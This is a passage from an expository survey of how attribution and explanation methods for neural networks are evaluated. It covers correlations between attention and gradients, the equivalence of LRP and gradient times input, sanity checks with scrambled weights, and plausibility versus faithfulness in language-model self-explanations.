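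### What the correlations took for granted

A low correlation fits equally well with attention missing what matters and with gradients and leave-one-out scores missing it. To count it against attention alone, a researcher has to trust the other two measures more. Jain and Wallace gave reasons for doing so: both measures have a clear meaning in terms of the model's output, and they agree with each other. They also wrote that they did not mean to treat these scores as "ground truth", and that how strong the correlation should be is a subjective question. Still, a weak correlation supports the conclusion that attention is "not explanation" only if gradients and leave-one-out scores are at least roughly right.

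Agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores supports both methods less than it seems to. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that setting a feature $x_i$ to zero changes the output $S$ by $x_i$ times the average gradient between zero and the feature's actual value. Gradient times input, which is essentially what Jain and Wallace used, multiplies $x_i$ by the gradient at the actual value. The two scores must therefore be close wherever the model is nearly linear between those points. Leave-one-out removes a word instead of zeroing it, so the relation is only approximate for text. But we should still expect some agreement from the mathematics, whether or not deletion is the right way to define importance.

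A shared factor also helps to explain the one setting where attention did well. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. They had held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients. In this simpler model, the gradient for word $t$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(\cdot)\;\alpha_t\;\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t},$$

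which contains the attention weight $\alpha_t$ as a factor. Part of the correlation is built in and would appear with random attention weights too. It isn't spurious, because in this model the weight really does scale what each word contributes. In the BiLSTM, every hidden state can carry information from every other word, so $\alpha_t$ no longer belongs to word $t$ alone.

Low correlations can also arise without a fault in either method, for example when the model barely needs attention for the task. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the model to spread its attention equally over all words, F1 on the hockey and baseball posts fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention had correlated worst with the other methods on this task. Low reliance on attention cannot fully explain the low correlations, however, because equal weights lowered F1 even less on a dataset of news articles, where the correlations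 with gradients were higher, at 0.35 and 0.42.

### The same standard applied to every method

Other researchers adopted the criterion. In 2020, for example, Mohankumar and colleagues changed a BiLSTM so that its attention correlated better with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. *Order in the Court* lists this work among several papers that presented higher agreement as a gain in faithfulness, then applies the same standard to every method it compares.

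The study compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT takes the difference between an output and the output for a reference input, and traces it back through the network. The SHAP approximations were Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. The models were DistilBERT, a compressed version of the transformer BERT, and a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's. The study used 500 random examples from each of five datasets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs.

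| Average Kendall's $\tau$ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Among the methods other than attention | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP (left out of the first row) | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP (left out of the first row) | 0.71 | 0.52 |

A $\tau$ of 0.43 means that two methods put about 71% of word pairs in the same order. A $\tau$ of 0.11 means they agree on 55% of pairs, and random ordering would give 50%.

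*Order in the Court* leaves the last two pairings out of the averages because their agreement reflects how similar the algorithms are. Including both would raise the average from 0.43 to 0.50 for the BiLSTM and from 0.11 to 0.19 for DistilBERT. A researcher could therefore make methods appear to agree considerably more just by adding ones closely related to those already in the comparison.

On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed among themselves. If weak correlation disqualifies attention, it also disqualifies LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. At most one of them could be close to an ideal ranking, and the correlations don't show which one. *Order in the Court* rejects correlation between methods as a criterion. A ranking of words compresses the model's behaviour drastically, and many different compressions may be equally faithful. If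 two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no fact about which of them matters more.

Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts future capital from two investments as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks first. If someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which reverses the order. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much each investment yields per extra dollar, while gradient times input measures how much each contributes to the total.

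The argument doesn't show that any particular method is faithful. Agreement would be low if many rankings were faithful, but also if most were wrong. Kendall's $\tau$ over all words is also hard to interpret, because most words in a long review hardly matter and their order may be close to random under any method. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this too, but pointed out that such noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

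### Disagreement in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* extends the comparison to tables and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. But the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The investment example suggests that this is because only the methods in the second pair multiply by the input, so the two pairs measure different things.

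The results also depended on the units being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples altered inputs, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of an image, compared with 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. On short news texts, most pairs of methods had the same word at the same rank for fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words.

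Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction. Nearly all of them considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One described two explanations of a loan denial, one listing bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and the other listing it as a reason against.

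In a separate online study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and could say which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7% of the conflicts that involved that method. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third cited a match with the participant's own intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the model. The figure of 86% for practitioners without a principled way to resolve conflicts also comes from this study and is based on only 14 people.

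The 2026 comparison of five methods on DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, suggests that the problem is not limited to DistilBERT, since even methods from the same family shared only about a third of the words they picked. But all the models in these comparisons, including DeBERTa-v3, are far smaller than the models behind current chatbots, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for those larger models.

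### Two methods, one calculation

Agreement can be as misleading as disagreement, most obviously when two methods turn out to be the same calculation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, looks nothing like a gradient method. It starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

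$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,a_i}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i + b_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The $\epsilon$-LRP version adds a tiny number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, showed that in many networks this procedure gives the same result as gradient times input. The proof is short if the network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $z_j$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let $S$ be the output score before any final sigmoid or softmax. Suppose that in some layer every share already equals activation times gradient:

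$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}$$

This holds at the output, where the share is $S$ and the gradient of $S$ with respect to itself is 1. Substituting it into the LRP rule, with $\epsilon$ negligible, gives

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}.$$

For a ReLU, $a_j/z_j$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Those are also the values of the ReLU's derivative. The sum is therefore exactly what the chain rule gives for the gradient with respect to $a_i$, so

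$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}.$$

The same step works for the next layer down, and the next, until it reaches the input, where $R_i = x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$.

LRP and gradient times input give the same scores on a small ReLU network. Let $x = (1, 2)$, with hidden units $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 3$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 0$, and output $S = 2h_1 + 5h_2 = 6$. The gradients with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 4 and 2, so gradient times input gives 4 and 4. LRP assigns all 6 to $h_1$. Each input contributes 2 of the 3 in $h_1$, so each receives $\frac{2}{3} \times 6 = 4$. These scores add up to 8 rather than 6 because LRP assigns $-2$ to the bias.

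Ancona and colleagues generalized the result by showing that, for any activation function $f$, $\epsilon$-LRP is gradient times input with each derivative $f'(z)$ replaced by the ratio $f(z)/z$. The two methods coincide for ReLUs because the ratio equals the derivative. With a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at $z = 0$, the ratio becomes very large near zero, and they found that $\epsilon$-LRP then concentrated its scores on a few features and produced nothing meaningful. The proof also requires the bias in the denominator and does not cover networks that multiply activations together, as transformers do in attention layers.

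More methods become equivalent under stricter conditions. If the network has no biases and the reference input is all zeros, DeepLIFT also equals $\epsilon$-LRP for ReLUs. So does integrated gradients, because scaling the input by a positive factor then scales every $z_j$ by the same factor. No ReLU switches on or off along the path from zero, so the gradient is constant. In such a network, agreement among the four methods would show only that the programmers had implemented them correctly.

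### Wrong together

When equivalent methods fail, they fail on the same cases. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network with this problem. A function that behaves the same way is

$$S = 0.1 + 0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 + 2).$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = -1$ the ReLU is inactive, the output is 0.1 and both gradients are zero. Gradient times input and LRP therefore both assign zero attribution to each input. Yet changing both inputs to 0 raises the output to 0.5. Occlusion would expose part of the error, because changing $x_2$ alone to 0 raises the output to 0.3.

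They found a similar failure in a trained network that had learned to recognize DNA sequences containing two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT gave both patterns high scores. The network's activation function was piecewise linear, so their proof implies that LRP would also have missed GATA.

Deliberate manipulation also carries over from one method to another. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that someone can manipulate explanations based on gradient times input, and notes that the proof applies "verbatim" to $\epsilon$-LRP. An auditor who used $\epsilon$-LRP to double-check gradient times input would gain no protection against this manipulation.

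### Many approximations of one function

Methods that are not identical may still be close relatives. Three of them can be written as $x_i$ times some version of the gradient:

| Method, with zero as the baseline | What it multiplies $x_i$ by |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | The gradient at the actual input |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient as all features grow together from zero to their actual values |
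| Occlusion | The average gradient as feature $i$ alone grows from zero to its actual value |

If the model is linear between the baseline and the input, the gradient is constant there and all three methods give the same, correct answer. If the model is nonlinear, they can differ even when each is computed correctly. Agreement among them therefore mostly indicates how close to linear the model is in that region.

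*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) cites a broader version of this view by Han and colleagues, who treat LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods as different local approximations of the model's function. On this view, each method's accuracy depends on the neighbourhood of inputs over which it is judged. That neighbourhood is wide for LIME and tiny for a plain gradient, and methods with different neighbourhoods can produce different attributions.

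Two attribution methods can also agree because their approximations leave out the same thing. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) uses a Taylor series to separate the effects of single features from the joint effects of several. Gradient times input, which keeps only the first-order terms, is one of five methods, including $\epsilon$-LRP, that do not fully account for interactions between features. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes fourteen methods in these terms. For the function $S = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is only 1. A second method that ignored the interaction in the same way would give the same scores.

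### SHAP and occlusion as stand-in truth

These relationships matter because researchers often use SHAP or occlusion as the correct answer, as documented in the DFKI catalogue. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of present and absent features. This is feasible for the seven features of COMPAS but not for a long text, so researchers use approximations, which can disagree. *Order in the Court* reports an average $\tau$ of 0.47 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on the BiLSTM, but just 0.09 on DistilBERT. A new method scored against "SHAP" on DistilBERT could therefore do well or badly depending on which approximation the researcher chose. Using Grad-SHAP as the reference will also favour integrated gradients, and using Deep-SHAP will favour DeepLIFT, because the methods in each pair are related.

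Occlusion has a better claim to be a reference because its scores are observed changes in the output, but they measure only the effect of removing one part of the input at a time. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either would be enough for the model, then deleting one of them changes nothing and both score zero. A method that correctly identifies both words would therefore be marked down against this reference. Ancona and colleagues also show that the occlusion map depends on the size of the grey square used to cover parts of an image, and that it focuses on the main subject only when the squares are large.

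### Maps that survive scrambled weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't use a second explanation method. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. Random weights contain nothing learned from the training data, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what the network learned. They randomized the layers one after another, starting at the output, in the image classifier Inception v3 and in smaller networks for digits and clothing. In a second version of the test, they retrained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

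Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, however many layers were random. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, which produces crisp, attractive images. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. The maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model.

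For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. A person could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation stayed high when it ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs included, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the input $x_i$ when the baseline is zero. For the same reason, every black pixel in a digit image scores exactly zero, whatever the network is. If four fifths of the pixels are black, any two such methods, or any two networks, agree perfectly on four fifths of the image. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the bird's outline also survives in LRP maps, as expected from the algebra above.

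Guided Backpropagation copies the input in a subtler way. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Nie and colleagues, who showed that under certain conditions this method and the related DeconvNet partly reconstruct the image. The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of random weights, $S = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)$. The plain gradient adds up $v_j w_j$ over the active units. A unit is active when $w_j \cdot x > 0$, so the active $w_j$ point, on average, in the direction of $x$. But $v_j$ is negative as often as positive, so these contributions mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the units with negative $v_j$. The remaining contributions all have a positive component along $x$, and with enough units their sum is close to a scaled copy of $x$. Two methods that both reconstruct the image will agree with each other on every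 image and every network.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) extended the criticism to many other methods that modify backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to scrambled weights. It also noted that the results depend on how one draws the random weights.

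*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a more serious objection by treating the test as a causal experiment with possible confounders. A map may stay the same because the method ignores the weights, or because of the images and the task. If every picture contains one bright object on a plain background, even a good method might highlight the object for both networks. Evidence is also growing that untrained networks of modern design compute useful features. On tasks designed to remove such confounders, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method never depends on the model, but it doesn't invalidate the mathematical analysis of random networks. Together, the result and the analysis suggest that Guided Backpropagation copies the image more for some networks and tasks than for others.

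Like Schuster and Boge's conditions, the test is mainly useful for rejecting methods. A method that assigned scores by scrambling the digits of the network's weights would pass easily but explain nothing. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test as a first check on new methods, not as a judgment of existing ones. In comparisons, the test can show when agreement between methods doesn't depend on the model, which further agreement could not show.

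### Agreement made to order

Schwarzschild and colleagues responded to the disagreement problem by changing the model. They trained small neural networks on three tables of data, with a loss that combined the usual penalty for wrong predictions with a penalty for disagreement between two attribution methods:

$$(1 - \lambda) \times \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{disagreement}$$

The disagreement term falls as the correlation between the plain gradient and integrated gradients rises, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

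After this training, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on California housing examples the network had not seen. Methods that were not used in the training also agreed more. For SmoothGrad and LIME, the share rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity, but were still more accurate than linear models.

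The higher agreement gives no new information about how accurate the methods were on the original network, because it was measured on a different one. Training also directly optimised agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is right. The gain for SmoothGrad and LIME is more informative, since it shows that training changed the function itself and did not merely exploit a quirk of two formulas. The trained networks were closer to linear, which should make local approximations more alike. But being closer to linear wasn't enough by itself, since networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues made more linear with weight decay instead showed almost no gain in agreement.

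The new explanations might have agreed because they had become uninformative. To test this, the researchers added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one of them appeared among the top five. The rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to below 1% for SmoothGrad on bank marketing data. So the explanations had not become uninformative, and some had improved. But the check only shows whether explanations favour useless features, not whether they rank the useful ones correctly.

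Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that consensus among attribution methods can act as a sanity check, because the choice of method matters less when the methods agree. Agreement does make the choice matter less, but it is weak evidence that the attributions are accurate if the model was trained to produce it.

Another response is to pool the conflicting explanations without changing the model. In *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023) tried six ways of doing this on four artificial datasets. Each dataset had a known rule, such as "output 0 if $F_2 F_3 / F_9 < F_{17}$, otherwise 1", and dozens of irrelevant features. They trained five kinds of model and pooled the scores from several attribution methods. The harmonic mean never identified the right features, and averaging each feature's rank did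 so in only 2 of 20 tests. Their own formula, which gives more weight to accurate models and confident predictions, did best.

Some of these failures may be due to the models. One of them, a nearest-neighbour model, explained only about 40% of the variation in one dataset, so it had probably not learned the rule, and a faithful explanation of it need not have matched the rule. The harmonic and geometric means also break down when scores are zero or negative, as attribution scores often are. But with the same models and the same scores, the answer changed with the formula used to combine them, so what the methods agree on depends partly on that formula.

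## Does it count as evidence that people find an explanation convincing?

When attribution methods conflict, many practitioners go with the explanation that matches their own intuition. Researchers often do something similar more systematically, by collecting people's explanations in advance and scoring a method on how closely its explanations match them. The score measures plausibility. Whether it is also evidence of faithfulness depends on whether the model reasons as people do, and on whether the method could have produced a convincing explanation even if it were unfaithful.

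### How researchers score plausibility

For text, the reference is usually a human rationale, the words an annotator marked as reasons for a label. ERASER (DeYoung et al., 2020) is a standard collection of such datasets and includes film reviews and sentence pairs. HateExplain has similar highlights for hate speech, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) suggests these highlights could serve as "ground-truth explanations".

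In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which two sets of marks agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each set's marks were placed at random. Suppose an annotator marks "acting is superb" in the nine-word review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", and a method marks "but", "acting" and "superb". They agree on seven words, two that both mark and five that neither marks, so $p_o = 7/9$. Random marking would give $p_e = (3/9)^2 + (6/9)^2 = 5/9$, so $\kappa$ is 0.5. A method that marked nothing would still agree with the annotator on six of the nine words, but its kappa would be 0.

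Brandl and Eberle asked four language models to pick out the words behind their own answers. On English film reviews, the models' agreement with the human rationales, measured by kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On claims about climate change it was only 0.12 to 0.24, but the human annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.36.

For images, researchers often compare an explanation with an outline or box that people have drawn around the object. In the Pointing Game, a popular test, a heat map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel falls inside the box. Other researchers have people or a language model rate explanations, and do the same for the labels of SAE units.

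### The watermark problem

Suppose an image classifier has learned to recognise horses by a faint watermark that one photographer left in the corner of every horse picture. A correct heat map would have its highest pixel on the watermark, not on the horse, so it would score zero in the Pointing Game. An edge detector doesn't use the classifier, but it would highlight a sharply focused horse on a plain field and score well. A researcher who chose between them by score would discard the heat map that revealed the classifier's fault.

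The annotators never looked at the classifier, so they would draw the same box whether it relied on the watermark or the horse. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation is bad or that it is a good explanation of a model that relies on the wrong features. More careful annotation wouldn't help to separate the two.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits and drew boxes around the digits. In a linear model, a pixel's contribution to a score is its value times its weight, so the correct explanation is known. They then changed the weights for one corner pixel so that it contributed the most to every digit's score. This raised all ten scores equally, so the model's answers didn't change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the correct explanation's Pointing Game score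 fell from 100% to 0%.

The analogy is imperfect because the watermark decides the model's answer, whereas the corner pixel raised every digit's score equally and so had no effect on which digit the model chose. Someone who wanted to know why the model answered "7" rather than "1" could reasonably object to a heat map that highlighted the pixel. But the experiment still shows how completely a heat map's score depends on where people expect a model to look.

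In a second experiment, Wang and Wang used VGG-16, an image classifier, with random weights. They raised its accuracy from 0.1% to 99.96% by changing the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. GradCAM heat maps of this untrained network look much less sensible than those of a trained one. Someone who saw only the untrained network's maps might conclude that GradCAM is a bad method, but a network that classifies by invisible changes to the pixels probably should have strange maps.

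Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this kind of problem that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of explanations at all. They also rule out tests that depend on the correct labels, because researchers need to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Brandl and Eberle, for example, collected models' explanations of film reviews only when the model answered correctly, which leaves out the cases where the models are most likely to have reasoned differently from people.

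An explanation can also help people without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

### What people take an explanation to claim

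In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that faithfulness isn't sufficient either. They studied models in which a selector picks some words from the text and a predictor gives the answer using only those words. Researchers had regarded the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input.

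Their example is an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the model has learned to associate "Iran" strongly with negative reviews, and its selector was trained to imitate human rationales, which tend not to give a country as a reason. The selector responds to "Iran" but passes on only "disappointed", and the predictor answers "Negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the answer to "Positive". The highlight looks just like a human rationale and is all the predictor saw, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the country played no part.

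Jacovi and Goldberg also found that the position of the highlights can carry information. On a dataset of news articles with four topics, a separate classifier could predict the models' answers from the pattern of highlighted positions alone in 35% to 42% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Nothing in the predictors' design prevented them from using this pattern, though the result doesn't show that they did.

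On this account, people read more into a highlight than the fact that some component received those words. They may take it as a summary of everything the answer was based on, or as evidence for an answer the model had already reached. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation "aligned" if people's interpretation of it matches how the model works. They propose changing the order of steps so that the model first answers from the full text. A selector then picks a highlight, and the model must give the same answer from the highlight alone. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the answer, but not that they include everything that influenced it. For example, the highlight "disappointed" might pass the test even if "Iran" also influenced the answer.

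Human judgment has a legitimate role here. Researchers have to ask people what they understand an explanation to mean before they can test whether it is true, though the test itself still has to involve the model.

### When plausibility is evidence

The strict rule against human judgment is a little too strong, because plausibility can be evidence of faithfulness. Let $r$ be the probability that a faithful explanation matches what people say, and $u$ the probability that an unfaithful one does. The likelihood ratio of a match is then $r/u$, so a match is evidence of faithfulness when $r > u$.

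If there is good reason to think that the model reasons as people do, the probability $r$ that a faithful explanation matches people's expectations might be 0.9. If unfaithful explanations match only 30% of the time, a match triples the odds that the explanation is faithful. For the classifier known to rely on a watermark, $r$ might be 0.05. A heat map that highlights the horse would then divide the odds by six, so it would be evidence against the method that produced it.

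Researchers need other evidence to explain a high $r$. They could crop out the watermark and check that the classifier still recognises horses, then cover the horse and check that it no longer does. Even then, a human rationale records what people say about their reasons, which may differ from how they decided. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

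A method is more likely to have a low $u$ if it has no access to human judgments. Occlusion meets this condition, but a text generator trained on human explanations does not, and its $u$ could be as high as its $r$.

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) reports that people preferred a text classifier's explanations after researchers had trained its attention to match human rationales. This preference doesn't show whether the training made the classifier rely on the words people rely on or only made its explanations look better.

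Plausibility also matters for reasons other than evidence. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that a faithful explanation can be too technical to use, but that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They criticize how researchers usually measure plausibility. A layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because of its terminology, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is wrong. In hate speech detection, annotators with different backgrounds can give different but equally valid reasons, so comparing explanations with a single reference rationale penalizes some good ones.

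### Measuring both at once

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared eight attribution methods on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They measured plausibility by overlap with human highlights. For faithfulness, they gave a multilingual model the same sentences in two languages and checked whether a method gave similar scores to corresponding words.

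They concluded that different methods did best on the two measures, but the most faithful method was almost as plausible as the most plausible one. Gradient times input had the highest faithfulness score, 0.72, and scored 0.651 for plausibility, against 0.653 for the plain gradient, the most plausible method. The gap between the two measures was much wider for a method that scores each word by the size of its activations in one layer, which scored 0.70 for faithfulness and only 0.44 for plausibility. But this method takes no account of the model's answer, so it can hardly explain why the model gave that answer rather than another. It could do well on the translation test simply by being consistent, so the human highlights may have been the better guide in this case.

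Zaman and Belinkov also wanted highlights in 15 languages, but the way they made them was circular. They highlighted the English sentences using the plain gradient, because it had matched human highlights best on a similar dataset, and then transferred the highlights to the translations. When they scored the plain gradient against this dataset, it got a perfect 1.0 in English, where it was being compared with itself. Its scores of 0.54 to 0.93 in the other languages mostly show how consistent it is across translations. Annotators corrected a small sample, and the original highlights matched the corrected ones fairly well, but the annotators had started from the method's own output. Zaman and Belinkov advise caution in using the dataset. Anyone who mistook it for human annotation would unfairly favor the plain gradient.

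Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a positive correlation between plausibility and a faithfulness score based on activation patching. They had six versions of Google's Gemma 2 answer questions and explain their answers. They then changed a few words of each question so that it called for a different answer, restored the original activations one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far this brought back the original answer. They did the same for the explanation. This gave them two tables of causal effects, one for the answer and one for the explanation, and they used the cosine similarity between the tables as the faithfulness score. The score is high when the answer and the explanation depend on the same internal activations.

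Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how plausible the explanations were. On both tasks where they made the comparison, models with more plausible explanations tended to have higher patching scores. They urge caution because the sample was small.

The correlation also doesn't show that, of two explanations from the same model, the more convincing one is more likely to be faithful. The six models were three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, and size and tuning could each raise plausibility and the patching score separately. An explanation can also depend on the same activations as the answer and still describe them falsely. Part of the plausibility score was itself a guess about faithfulness, because one of the six questions put to GPT-4o was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, and GPT-4o saw only the question,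 the answer, the explanation and some human-written examples.

The choice of faithfulness score matters too. On commonsense questions, the tuned models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters had similar patching scores, 0.39 and 0.37. On a related measure that uses SHAP instead of patching, they scored 0.89 and 0.15.

### Language models that explain themselves

When a language model explains its own answer, $u$ is likely to be high. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, note that training on vast amounts of human writing and then on human feedback teaches these models to produce convincing reasons. In one example, a model must judge whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When option B means "plausible", the model chooses B and explains that throw-ins are common in football. When the options are swapped so that B means "implausible",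 it still chooses B and explains that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throw-ins. The model doesn't mention the order of the options in either explanation.

Human ratings may not show when a model's explanations of its decisions improve. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training models so that their explanations would depend on the same parts of the input as their decisions. Three annotators rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. The ratings were meant only to check that training hadn't made the explanations worse to read, but the original average was already so close to the maximum that it had almost no room to rise.

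Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) measured plausibility and faithfulness in ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked each model to make a small edit to a text that would change its own answer. Faithfulness was the share of edits that changed the answer, and plausibility was the share of edited words that fell inside the human rationale. Both rose strongly with model size, much as Yeo and colleagues had found.

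Within a single model, however, edits could match the human rationales better yet change the answer less often. A prompt that told the model to list the words behind its answer first and then edit only those usually increased the overlap between the edits and the human rationales. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the overlap rose from 0.43 to 0.60, while the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 92% to 82%. The same thing happened in all six tests of the three largest Qwen models, but in 11 of the other 14 tests, edits made with the new prompt changed the answer more often. The large Qwen models also made smaller edits with the new prompt, which may explain part of the fall, because a smaller edit is less likely to change an answer.

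Sun reports a similar tension in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Highlights that link phrases in different parts of a text did best on most measures, but their agreement with human annotations traded off against their comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed.

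Brandl and Eberle also masked words and measured how the model's preference for its answer changed. Masking the words a model had chosen as its reasons usually weakened this preference at least as quickly as masking the words people had marked. Attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting markers, such as the one that tells the model where a text begins. These scores may be accurate, because the models need the markers for their internal processing, even though a person would see them as an obvious error.

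The masking test seems to favour the models' own explanations over the attribution methods, but the comparison was uneven. Brandl and Eberle ordered the words chosen by people and by models according to their measured effect on the model's preference, which is the quantity the test uses. For the attribution methods, they used each method's own ranking. When they masked the model-chosen words in random order, the effect was much weaker.

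Self-explanations can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model predicted the behaviour of the model being explained, with and without that model's explanations. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 36.5% of the wrong predictions. This is better evidence than a plausibility rating because the score depends on how the model behaves. However, an explanation can help predict behaviour without describing the computation behind it.

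Replacing human raters with AI models doesn't remove the influence of convincing text. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. Without explanations, the judges accepted an average of 76.7% of the correct answers and 57.6% of the wrong ones. With an ordinary justification for each answer, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance (the first rate divided by the second) fell slightly, from 1.33 to 1.24. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers overall, without clearly making them better at telling right from wrong. The effect varied across judges, and two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

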